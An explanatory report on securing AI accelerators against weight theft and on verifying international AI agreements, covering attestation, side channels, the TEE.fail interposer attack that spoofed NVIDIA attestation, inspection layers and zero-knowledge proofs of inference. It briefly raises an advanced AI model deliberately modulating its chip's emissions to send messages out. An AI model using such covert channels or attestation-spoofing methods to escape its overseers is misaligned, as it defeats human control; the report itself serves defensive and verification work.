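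For attestation, the accelerator signs a record of the firmware it started, using a key that the host cannot read. NVIDIA runs a service that compares reports from the accelerator and the host processor against approved values. If everything matches, the developer can send the keys that decrypt the model. This keeps the developer from giving its weights to a fake or altered machine, as long as nobody has extracted the signing key. The approved software also has to be safe, because attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. The check usually happens once, at startup, but the SL5 Standard calls for continuous checks with logs that reveal tampering.

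Memory isolation blocks the host from reading certain parts of the accelerator's memory. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to block the host's access before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting any results before restoring access. This protects the weights from a hacked host or a dishonest administrator, but the host still chooses the operations, so it could leak the weights through a series of them that looks harmless. They suggest two remedies. Firmware could accept only approved sequences, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that those do not leak the weights.

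Encrypted links protect data as it moves between chips. Without them, a thief could use a bus analyser, a common hardware-testing tool, to record everything that passes between host and accelerator. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that NVIDIA's accelerators vary the encryption with every message, so identical data looks different each time. Each message also carries a tag that reveals changes, and both ends count messages so that nobody can record one and send it again. These protections depend on the chips at both ends keeping their keys safe, and they do not hide how much data passes or when.

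Tamper detection protects against an attacker who opens the chip. Sensors detect the intrusion, and the chip erases its keys before anyone can read them. Many secure devices protect only the small component that holds the keys, but the SL5 Standard extends tamper protection to the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted. The sensors have to react faster than the attacker without causing too many false alarms. If each of 20,000 accelerators had one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have five or six a day, and each could interrupt a training run. An attacker could also trigger the alarms to cause disruption. Choosing the right sensitivity takes someone who understands both the attacks and the chip's operating conditions.

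### Side channels

A chip can leak secrets even if all these protections work as intended. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of research on side channels, concludes that attackers can use power consumption, timing and patterns of memory use to reconstruct a model's design, extract weights and recover users' inputs.

Some of these signals travel through the air. *Kraken* (2026) reports what may be the first demonstration that a language model running on a graphics card leaks information through electromagnetic signals that can be picked up at a distance. The card was an RTX 4090, a consumer product, so the result may not apply to a data centre where thousands of accelerators run side by side.

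*Kraken* also points out that some thieves need to steal only a small part of a model. If a company adapts a public model by changing a few of its weights, the thief can download the rest. This does not work against a frontier developer that has never published its base model. Stealing a trillion weights through faint signals would be far harder, and an attacker with enough access to try might find an easier way. Side channels look more useful for stealing something small, such as an encryption key or a model's design.

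Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless require the most capable models to run in racks shielded to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. They also worry that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary its chip's emissions to send messages out.

### How current accelerators compare with SL5

The draft SL5 Standard uses NVIDIA's Blackwell generation as its example of current products. The table compares the standard's requirements with what Thiergart and colleagues, and Nertney and Mandakolathur, report about Blackwell.

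| Protection | SL5 Standard | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Identity key built into the chip | Yes |
| Secure boot | Only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Yes |
| Attestation | Proof that does not rely on the host | Yes, but NVIDIA combines it with evidence from the host processor |
| Memory isolation | Controlled by the accelerator | Depends on the host processor |
| Encrypted links | All links between accelerators | Yes, for up to eight accelerators assigned to one virtual machine |
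| Tamper protection | Wherever data is unencrypted | Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope |
| Control of code | Every program signed, leaky sequences blocked | Code checks depend on the host processor, and nothing blocks leaky sequences |

Blackwell is better than the previous generation, Hopper, which left the fast links between accelerators unencrypted. But Blackwell's isolation is only as strong as that of the host processor, which comes from a different company, usually Intel or AMD.

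NVIDIA's threat model, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks" and lists protection against basic ones as a goal, so Thiergart and colleagues slightly overstate when they write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. For example, Nertney and Mandakolathur say that interposers (devices that an attacker inserts between two components to watch or change the data passing between them) on the host's memory should not be able to leak data. But NVIDIA leaves the protection of that memory to the makers of the host processor, and neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop interposers.

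NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation is now in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes it as the first platform to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing to a whole rack, including the processors, the accelerators and the links between them. NVIDIA also makes the host processor, so customers no longer have to combine two companies' protections. The company claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that models run almost as fast with these protections as without them, which, if true, removes one of the main reasons for leaving them off.

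At 72 accelerators per rack, a training cluster of 20,000 accelerators needs about 280 racks, and the traffic between them travels over a different network. NVIDIA sells separate software that it says can encrypt this traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. Rack-wide encryption also does not determine whether the accelerator or the host processor controls access to the weights, or whether the chip erases its keys when someone opens it. A developer aiming for SL5 would need clear answers to both questions before ordering.

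### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

In October 2025, six researchers disclosed an attack on the host processors that confidential computing relies on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes an interposer they built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

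The interposer sees only encrypted data, but these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers worked out secrets from the repetitions. They recovered an Intel processor's attestation key from a machine officially rated as fully up to date and trusted. They also extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's newest processors, despite an extra feature meant to prevent this kind of attack.

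The stolen Intel key let the attackers sign false statements about any machine. They ran work on unprotected accelerators and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting a genuine report from an accelerator in another computer as their own. They did not have to break into the accelerators. A developer that relied on this check could have sent them its model's decryption keys.

Two other attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers on servers with an older type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new attack does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning mitigations. AMD may be partly changing its position, since *AMD SEV-SNP* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun to exclude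 fewer physical attacks.

The same primer argues that these attacks confirm that chipmakers were right to leave physical attacks out of scope. This exclusion is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly fears a hacked host or a curious administrator, but it does not help a developer that expects a state to put an agent in the server room. Chipmakers never promised protection against physical attacks, so such a developer has to find it elsewhere or persuade them to add it.

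Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. They combined a flaw in the security processor with another in the circuit that guards the chip's fuses. A chip with these flaws can prove that its firmware is up to date and still be insecure.

### Can guards replace tamper-resistant chips?

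A developer could guard the building instead of the chip. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an attacker has to install an interposer on the machine itself, so machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of confidential computing now check where a processor is, or accept only processors they know are in a secure place.

Guards work less well against people who are allowed in. Technicians regularly open servers to replace failed parts, and a spy who recruits one gains physical access. Nevo sees hardware security as especially promising against such insiders. A developer also has little control over the guards if it rents its machines or installs a model on a customer's premises. The problem is worst for treaty inspectors, because the state they are checking may own both the machines and the building.

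Strict physical security could make tamper-resistant accelerators much less urgent for a developer that keeps its weights in its own building. The developer would still need a root of trust, secure boot and memory isolation, because these also protect against attackers who come in over the network.

### Why nobody can add the protection later

A chip company can change little about a design after tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. Firmware and software can still change, but they can only use the circuits already on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop, and that a customer has to discuss its requirements with the manufacturer before the architecture is settled.

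NVIDIA first prototyped confidential computing on its Ampere chips. The prototype could keep data secret but not code, and could not prevent tampering with either. Full protection required new circuits in the next generation. NVIDIA's engineers asked for these late in the H100's hardware development, and the company still managed to include them. A determined company can therefore add security circuits after design has begun, but only before tapeout.

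Customers had to wait for confidential computing software even after the H100's circuits were ready. The chip reached the market in late 2022, according to Edgeless Systems, and the software followed in July 2023. Nertney and Mandakolathur date the software's general release to February 2024, more than a year after the chip went on sale.

Some features also need several companies to act together. On Hopper, data must pass through an encrypted holding area in the host's memory before reaching the accelerator, which slows the transfer. Blackwell can encrypt data directly as it crosses the connection, but only if the host processor and any switch in between also support this. In August 2025, NVIDIA still described this method as something for the future.

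The weakness behind TEE.fail shows how long the effects of a design decision can last. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier scheme for personal computers protected against such attacks. Intel gave up some of that protection on servers so that it could cover up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. According to the researchers, Intel has indicated that an update cannot repair the encryption in existing processors, so customers can only guard their servers better or replace the processors.

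If a chip takes three years from its first architectural decisions to delivery, a developer that hires its first hardware security specialist in October 2026 could not deliver a chip shaped by that specialist's requirements until October 2029. Signal Integrity Journal's *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI With Rubin* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive as saying that the company releases a new generation every year. At that pace, the chips due in 2027 and 2028 would already be well advanced when the specialist arrived. October 2029 is near the end of the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028/2029. If the software then took as long as it did for the H100, the protection would not be generally available until about the end of 2030.

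The three years are an assumption, and the H100 suggests that a company in a hurry can take less time. But hiring ten specialists in 2029 would not make up for having none in 2026. Late hiring does less harm in infrastructure security, because a new engineer can change the settings of a network that already exists.

### What the specialists do

Chip companies need people who can design these protections without making the chip too slow or expensive. These designers have to understand circuits, firmware and cryptography, and know how an attacker would open a chip or measure its power use.

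AI developers need specialists even if they buy all their chips. Someone has to turn general security goals into precise contract requirements early enough for the manufacturer to act on them. The SL5 Standard also calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The testers must check that the host cannot read isolated memory, that the attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A network engineer would not normally know how to do this.

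Independent researchers are needed to test the resulting protections by attacking them. This is hard, partly because NVIDIA's confidential computing contains proprietary and undocumented components, so outsiders have to work out how a protection functions before they can test it.

The total number of people needed may be small, since one good team can protect every copy of a chip it designs. But the need grows with the number of different designs. Guo and Tomlinson write that model developers and companies that run models for others are increasingly making their own chips. Google has its Tensor Processing Units and Amazon has Trainium. A security team at NVIDIA doesn't directly protect these chips, so each company needs its own specialists or has to hire them from another firm. If a company needs five such people and can't find them, the shortage will barely show up in chip industry statistics,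 but the company's next chip may lack an important protection.

### How scarce are they?

The evidence that hardware security specialists will be needed early is much stronger than the evidence that there are too few of them. The claim of a shortage still rests mainly on the opinions of 80,000 Hours and Chaver. Forecasts of a general shortage of chip workers would add little support, because chip factories employ many technicians and process engineers who never deal with security. The industry could be short of chip workers but have enough hardware security specialists, or the reverse.

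Secrecy is probably a particular obstacle in anti-tamper work. Nevo writes that the US government has not shared some of its anti-tamper technology because of sensitivities. Armed forces need to protect equipment that an enemy might capture and take apart, so people who work on military hardware may already know how to solve some of the problems that AI chips present. But they may not be free to use that knowledge in a commercial product. Outsiders can't easily tell how many such people there are, or how much of what they know remains secret.

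Nevo wants the government to license or release the relevant technology and to pay for transferring it to industry. He also proposes permanent test centres, run by a government agency, where specialists would try to break into AI hardware. These centres could also train people. For the same experts, changing the secrecy rules might achieve more than raising salaries.

It is easier to learn how to attack hardware than how to defend it. Six people from two universities and a small company developed the TEE.fail attack with equipment that cost less than many laptops, so students can learn to find hardware flaws without access to a chip factory. Designing a defence for a chip that has to be fast, cheap and ready on time is harder to practise outside a chip company.

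More specialists would not necessarily have prevented the weakness in server processors. Intel's engineers already had a stronger scheme and replaced it to protect more memory, and both Intel and AMD chose to leave physical attacks out of scope. If most customers do not ask for protection against such attacks, a chip company has little reason to pay for it, however many experts it employs. The SL5 Standard proposes that AI developers write security features into their purchase contracts. A few large developers that asked for the same features could have considerable influence, but they would have to agree on them while the chips were still being designed.

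## What expertise would checking compliance with AI rules require?

In compliance verification, the state that owns the chips, the building and the network may be the one trying to cheat, whereas a developer that hardens its chips is protecting its own property. An inspector has to show that a rival's declared AI work is what it claims to be, and that the rival is not secretly doing other large-scale work. The rival will want to reveal almost nothing else, since its models, data and code could help a competitor or an enemy.

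*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with AI rules. This RAND working paper from July 2025 draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations. It had not been formally peer reviewed when it was published.

Baker and colleagues limit the problem to work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. This covers frontier training and mass deployment, and exempts universities and small companies. It also leaves out a dangerous model run on a few dozen machines. A typical rule might require developers to test each frontier model for its ability to help build weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Most of the checking is the same whatever the rule, because the inspector first has to identify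 the models, data and code, and can then run the tests the rule requires. They leave it to others to choose rules that reduce the danger and to decide how to punish a state that breaks them.

### The four claims an inspector has to check

Under this framework, organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they used them for. An inspector then checks four claims:

- The declared work took place as described, so that a model really came from the stated code and data.
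- The declared work obeyed the rules, for example because the model passed its safety tests.
- The declared data centres did no other large job.
- Nobody has an undeclared cluster, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

If all four claims are true, there has been no large violation, unless several small ones add up to one. Inspectors can allow for that by setting a stricter threshold for each claim.

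A state that wants to cheat will lie about the claim inspectors are least likely to disprove. If inspectors have a 90% chance of exposing a lie about any of three claims but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the state will hide a cluster, and the chance of catching it will be 20%. A country with excellent hardware specialists could therefore have a poor inspection system if nobody there knows how to find a concealed building.

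Checking the first two claims means running tests on secret material, for which Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters" of computers. The inspector supplies and guards the computers, so the inspected state cannot falsify the tests. The inspected state controls the room and blocks any wire, radio signal or storage device that could carry its secrets out. Only a short result, perhaps just a pass or a fail, leaves the room. Each side needs its own experts because it can't take the other's word that the arrangement is safe.

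The paper groups the main methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could check all four claims by itself, so if a state deceives one layer, another might still catch it.

### Evidence from the chips themselves

The first layer uses security features inside the accelerators. Secure boot would make each chip run software that the inspector accepts. This software would record what the chip does and sign certificates confirming, for example, that a model came from particular code and data. This layer gives the fullest view because the others observe the chip from outside or rely on what people reveal.

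The recording software has to recognise a model that its owner has disguised. A developer could store forbidden weights in a file that looks like ordinary output, or create training data inside the cluster so that no training data appears to enter it. Working out which numbers in memory serve as weights is an open problem, and solving it requires someone who knows how AI programs use memory and how people hide data.

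The inspector also may not trust the chip's designer. An ordinary customer relies on the manufacturer's certificates, but a US inspector in China might be examining a Chinese chip whose designer answers to the state under inspection. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the declared design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and taking them apart destroys them. Inspectors would also have to check the design itself for backdoors.

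Current chips are probably not secure enough for this layer. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. Replacing 4 million H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Taps and sensors

Two layers use separate devices, which inspectors could design purely for security and add to existing clusters. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between machines. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. The tap therefore has to sample the data or analyse it as it passes. Links between individual accelerators are at least ten times faster, and tapping them would mean redesigning proprietary hardware.

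Nobody yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Encryption makes this harder, because a tap on an encrypted link is useless unless the owner shares the key, and the SL5 Standard calls for encrypting all links between accelerators. The same cluster may therefore have to keep spies out while giving inspectors access, which is a difficult design problem for infrastructure and cryptography specialists.

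Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. They are simpler than taps and reveal less, but inspectors can only infer what the chips are doing. A precise estimate may require a sensor for every accelerator, which means making and installing millions. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The owner may reasonably suspect that these devices contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage, and the inspector may reasonably suspect that the owner has tampered with the readings. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple designs that everyone can examine and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

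### What staff may reveal

The other three layers depend on people. Employees can report a violation, contradict each other in interviews, or talk to a foreign intelligence service. Hundreds of people usually know something about a frontier model. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and probably leave out many others, such as data centre maintenance staff.

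If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 95% with 300 such people and 18% with 20. A state hiding a violation will therefore keep the group small and choose its members carefully. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of a report, since a frightening security service would discourage everyone at once. AI systems that do more of the research would shrink the group further.

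Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that the state cannot easily keep employees and inspectors apart. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could also help. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but the paper does not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

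Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the cooperation of the state being checked. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But other countries may be unable to check evidence obtained in secret.

These layers need few inventions, so they could be ready long before the technical ones. They require people who can interview and protect sources and who understand enough about AI to notice a false answer. They also support the technical layers, because tampering with a chip design involves people too. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design.

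### Re-running part of the work

An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating only parts of it. The developer hands over its code, its data and the checkpoints it saved during training. The inspector picks some checkpoints at random, trains from each to the next, and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer declared. The inspector must do this on computers it trusts, which could be the trusted clusters described above.

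If a training run has 1,000 segments and 50 of them are false, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, using 6% of the compute of the whole run. If just one segment is false, the chance falls to 6%. Sampling is therefore more likely to detect widespread false reporting than brief tampering, such as adding a backdoor late in training.

Rerunning an honestly reported computation does not always give exactly the same result. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. An accelerator has thousands of processing units working in parallel, and they may not finish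 in the same order each time.

In training, each step builds on the one before, so tiny differences can grow. In deployment, a model may give two possible next words almost the same probability. A small rounding difference can then change the choice, and the rest of the answer may be completely different. Many systems also choose words partly at random, so the inspector needs a record of the random numbers.

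Inspectors therefore have to accept results that are close enough. If they allow too little difference, they will accuse honest developers, but if they allow too much, a cheat can hide changes within the margin. Shorter segments give differences less time to grow. Developers can also make the chips work in a fixed order, but this often slows the chips down.

Checking gets harder if the inspector distrusts the developer's chips and uses another kind, which may round numbers differently. Imitating the original chip in software would avoid this, but one interviewee estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself. Someone has to judge how large a difference in results rounding alone could explain, and that takes experience with numerical software and the low-level programs that run on accelerators.

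Even a perfect match may not be enough, because a developer might invent a training history that reproduces well although the model came from something else. Inspectors therefore need further tests to rule out such forgeries. Baker and colleagues list several possible tests but are not sure which would be sufficient. Knowing how much spare computing power the developer had helps, because a forgery may take a lot of it.

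### Accounting for computing power

An inspector who has confirmed the declared work still has to find out whether the cluster did anything else. One way is to estimate all the operations it performed and subtract those that the declarations explain:

operations = chips × maximum speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of their maximum speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The owner declares 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how many operations are left over at three levels of utilisation, and how many of the chips could have done them in the same 90 days.

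| True utilisation | Total operations | Unexplained | Chips needed for the unexplained work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 20% | About 1,960 |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8% | About 810 |
| 32% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | None | None |

At 40% utilisation, the owner could have kept nearly 2,000 chips busy on a secret project for three months, which is close to what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, while at 32% there is no discrepancy to explain. Without an accurate utilisation figure, the inspector cannot tell a serious violation from an honest company with a slow network.

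Clusters run below full speed for many ordinary reasons. Chips wait for data from other chips, machines fail, and some programs repeat calculations to save memory. An owner with something to hide will exaggerate these problems. To challenge the owner's explanation, the inspector needs someone who can estimate how fast the cluster should have run, given the model, the network and how the work was divided. Each percentage point of error in that estimate means missing, or wrongly reporting, the work of about 250 chips.

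Power meters give a second estimate, since a chip that is waiting normally draws less power than one that is calculating. If a supposedly slow cluster uses as much power as a fast one, the inspector has reason to ask more questions. But specialists have to predict how much power a job should take.

The owner could also understate how fast the chips are. If each could really do 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the unexplained share at 40% utilisation would rise from a fifth to a third. Inspectors can check a chip's speed roughly by comparing it with known chips, or more precisely by scanning its circuits.

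AI companies presumably employ engineers who can model cluster performance, because wasted computing time costs them money. These engineers may not think of their work as security, so a search for security specialists would probably miss them.

### Which specialists the open problems need

Baker and colleagues list research problems that they consider difficult, important and understudied. The table matches the main ones to the specialists who could work on them.

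| Open problem | Specialists most needed |
|---|---|
| Recognising disguised models and data on a chip | Security combined with machine learning |
| Checking that a scanned chip matches its design | Hardware security, formal verification |
| Designing security features that rival states can accept | Hardware security, cryptography |
| Working out from intercepted data what a cluster did | Infrastructure security, low-level accelerator programming |
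| Making taps, sensors and tamper-proof server cases | Hardware security, supply-chain security |
| Building clusters that both sides can secure | Infrastructure, physical and personnel security |
| Detecting forged training histories | Security combined with machine learning |
| Predicting a cluster's speed and power use | Cluster performance engineering |
| Attacking the finished system as a state would | Offensive security |

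Checking compliance draws on several specialisms, of which hardware security appears most often. 80,000 Hours also sees a need for people who can translate between the technology and the law, because a treaty that gets a technical detail wrong may be easy to evade.

Experience in one of these fields is only a start, because security engineers can usually trust somebody, such as the chipmaker or the cloud company, whereas here the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user might all be working together on a government's orders. Several experts Baker and colleagues interviewed remarked on how much this differs from the threats they normally consider. The paper found that most of the listed problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025, which fits the small number of contributors Chaver counted.

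The list includes no problems from the three layers that depend on people, partly because the research was unclassified, so it may understate the need for interviewers and intelligence officers.

### Checking where chips are

Location checks, Chaver's example of an idea that became an Nvidia feature, have progressed further than most of these proposals. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed making location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips.

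One method checks a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another machine near the server could then answer in the chip's place.

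A chip's location also does not show who is using it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These chips would pass a location check, so enforcing the rule requires identifying the customer. A treaty would often also require knowing what program the customer runs.

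Under a treaty, location checks would mainly help to find undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues propose a broader system in which inspectors follow random samples of chips from factory to destruction. Chips made before the system began would be hard to trace. A feature in Nvidia's products would also cover only part of China's computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, as China tried to build its own.

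### Early prototypes

Parts of the technology already work on a small scale. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. Anthropic's prototype for tracing answers to a set of weights comes close to checking the first of the inspector's four claims. Chaver mentions Amodo Design, a consultancy that builds prototypes under contract and can show policymakers what is possible.

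In the two Anthropic projects, the model's owner wanted the check to succeed. An inspector facing a hostile owner needs the check to succeed even though the owner may have altered the machine.

The known funding is small for a problem of this size. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for devices that monitor AI chips from outside, and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for verification and related hardware. These sums could pay for research teams and prototypes but not for equipping data centres.

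### Has the US–China dialogue taken up verification?

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue after their presidents met in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements in which the two governments promise talks on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention inspections or any other check on what the two countries are building.

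The plans for the next meeting did not go much further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and keeping humans in control. Sharing test methods could help later inspectors, who would need tests that both states accept, but each state would still be testing its own models.

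According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) refers more generally to guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check compliance.

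The six layers would be poorly suited to the military rule anyway. A system that recommends a missile strike might run on a few chips, and its weights wouldn't show whether an officer reviewed the recommendation. Counting the computing operations wouldn't show how the armed forces use the system either, though informants and spies might find out.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the US-China dialogue to produce incident notification, not comprehensive rules. One of them, the China analyst Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The channel would probably also need technical staff. It could get both governments used to exchanging technical information, but each would still have to trust the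 other's reports.

As of late November 2026, there is no public sign that the dialogue has taken up verification, though the governments may have discussed it privately.

### Is it too early to build the tools?

No treaty limits large-scale AI training, so specialists could spend years on inspection tools that nobody uses. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Better tools would not change that if the governments do not want to restrain themselves.

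Baker and colleagues reply that political will can appear suddenly. The Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fairly quick international cooperation, and an AI disaster might do the same. Negotiators would then have to use whatever tools existed, since no government is likely to give up an advantage in return for inspections that engineers hope to make possible in five years. The tools may also be useful without a treaty. Export officials who could check how a chip is used might not have to ban sales to a whole country, and a government could check that its own companies obey the law.

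Waiting also makes violations easier to hide. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,250 in two years, which could fall below a threshold set in thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues accept that inspections cannot hold back a given capability for ever. They see the purpose of inspections as overseeing the newest models while other defences catch up.

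A more serious weakness is that the technical layers have never faced a state determined to defeat them. The paper concedes that such a state could probably get round them until much more research is done. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. But only the three that depend on people are nearly ready, and one effective security service might defeat all three. If those three succeed or fail together, their combined chance is only 50%.

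Monitoring can also do harm. A network tap could be used for espionage. Some proposals would make chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission, which would help against hidden clusters but could also let one state switch off another's computers. A government could also use a treaty inspection programme at home, to watch its own researchers or keep out competitors. Baker and colleagues want to limit monitoring to large clusters, let only small amounts of information out and require several parties to approve any enforcement. These limits would have to be part of the design from the start, because a government that already has a more intrusive system may not want to give it up.

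Uncertainty about a treaty is a good reason not to fit millions of sensors now, but a weaker reason to delay research, which costs far less and takes years. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes and pilot projects, having the best available attackers try to defeat them, and only then moving to manufacture. The early stages need fairly few people, but they have to be unusually good, because a mistake they overlook could end up in every data centre under inspection.

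## Where are cryptographers and formal verification specialists needed?

Most of the open problems in compliance verification need hardware or infrastructure specialists, but a few need cryptographers or people who can prove designs correct. Security engineers can handle the everyday cryptography in an AI data centre without their help. They use standard algorithms and well-tested libraries to encrypt disks and network links, sign software and store keys, and they mainly worry about configuration mistakes.

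Research-level work is needed where no library exists, or where the known methods are too slow for a large model. Developers and inspectors might want it for proving facts about a secret model, computing on data without decrypting it, and sharing control of a key among parties who distrust each other. Sharing control of a key takes very little computing power, while the other two can take far more than running the model.

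### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose a data centre's operator claims that multiplying matrix *A* by matrix *B* gives *C*. An inspector could repeat the multiplication, but the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster test in the 1970s. The inspector picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, calculates *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*.

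If *C* is right, the two sides always agree. If *C* is wrong, at least one of its entries is wrong, and that error affects the comparison only if the random digit for its column is 1. Whatever the other digits are, at most one of that digit's two values can make the sides agree, so one round misses the error at most half the time. The chance that twenty rounds all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in 1,050,000.

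For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 10,000³ = 10¹² multiplications. Each round of the test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. Twenty rounds take 6 × 10⁹, or 0.6% of the full calculation. The data centre's operator has to hand over *C* before seeing *r*, because otherwise the operator could choose an error that cancels out in the test.

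AI chips round their results, however, so an honestly computed *C* differs slightly from the exact product and fails the test. The inspector has to allow a margin, with the same risks as when re-running part of a training run. The test also provides no confidentiality, because the inspector needs all three matrices, and one of them usually contains the developer's weights.

### Proving which model gave an answer

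A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement might be that a particular set of weights produced a given answer to a given prompt.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it cannot later match to different ones. When it answers a prompt, it also commits to the intermediate results of the calculation. It must then answer random challenges about these results, and a false result has a negligible chance of passing, much as in Freivalds' test. Random masks keep the responses from revealing the weights. In practice, a public formula derives the challenges from the commitments, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

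Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. In the same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a similar system that does not hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
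|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used per token | 32 billion parameters, all used |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one accelerator | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
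| Time to check a proof | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads are not directly comparable because Anthropic measured FlashProve against widely used serving software, while Solberg measured Sable against his own program for running the same model.

Both systems are far faster than earlier ones. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds. Older claims that such proofs are hopelessly slow for large models are therefore out of date.

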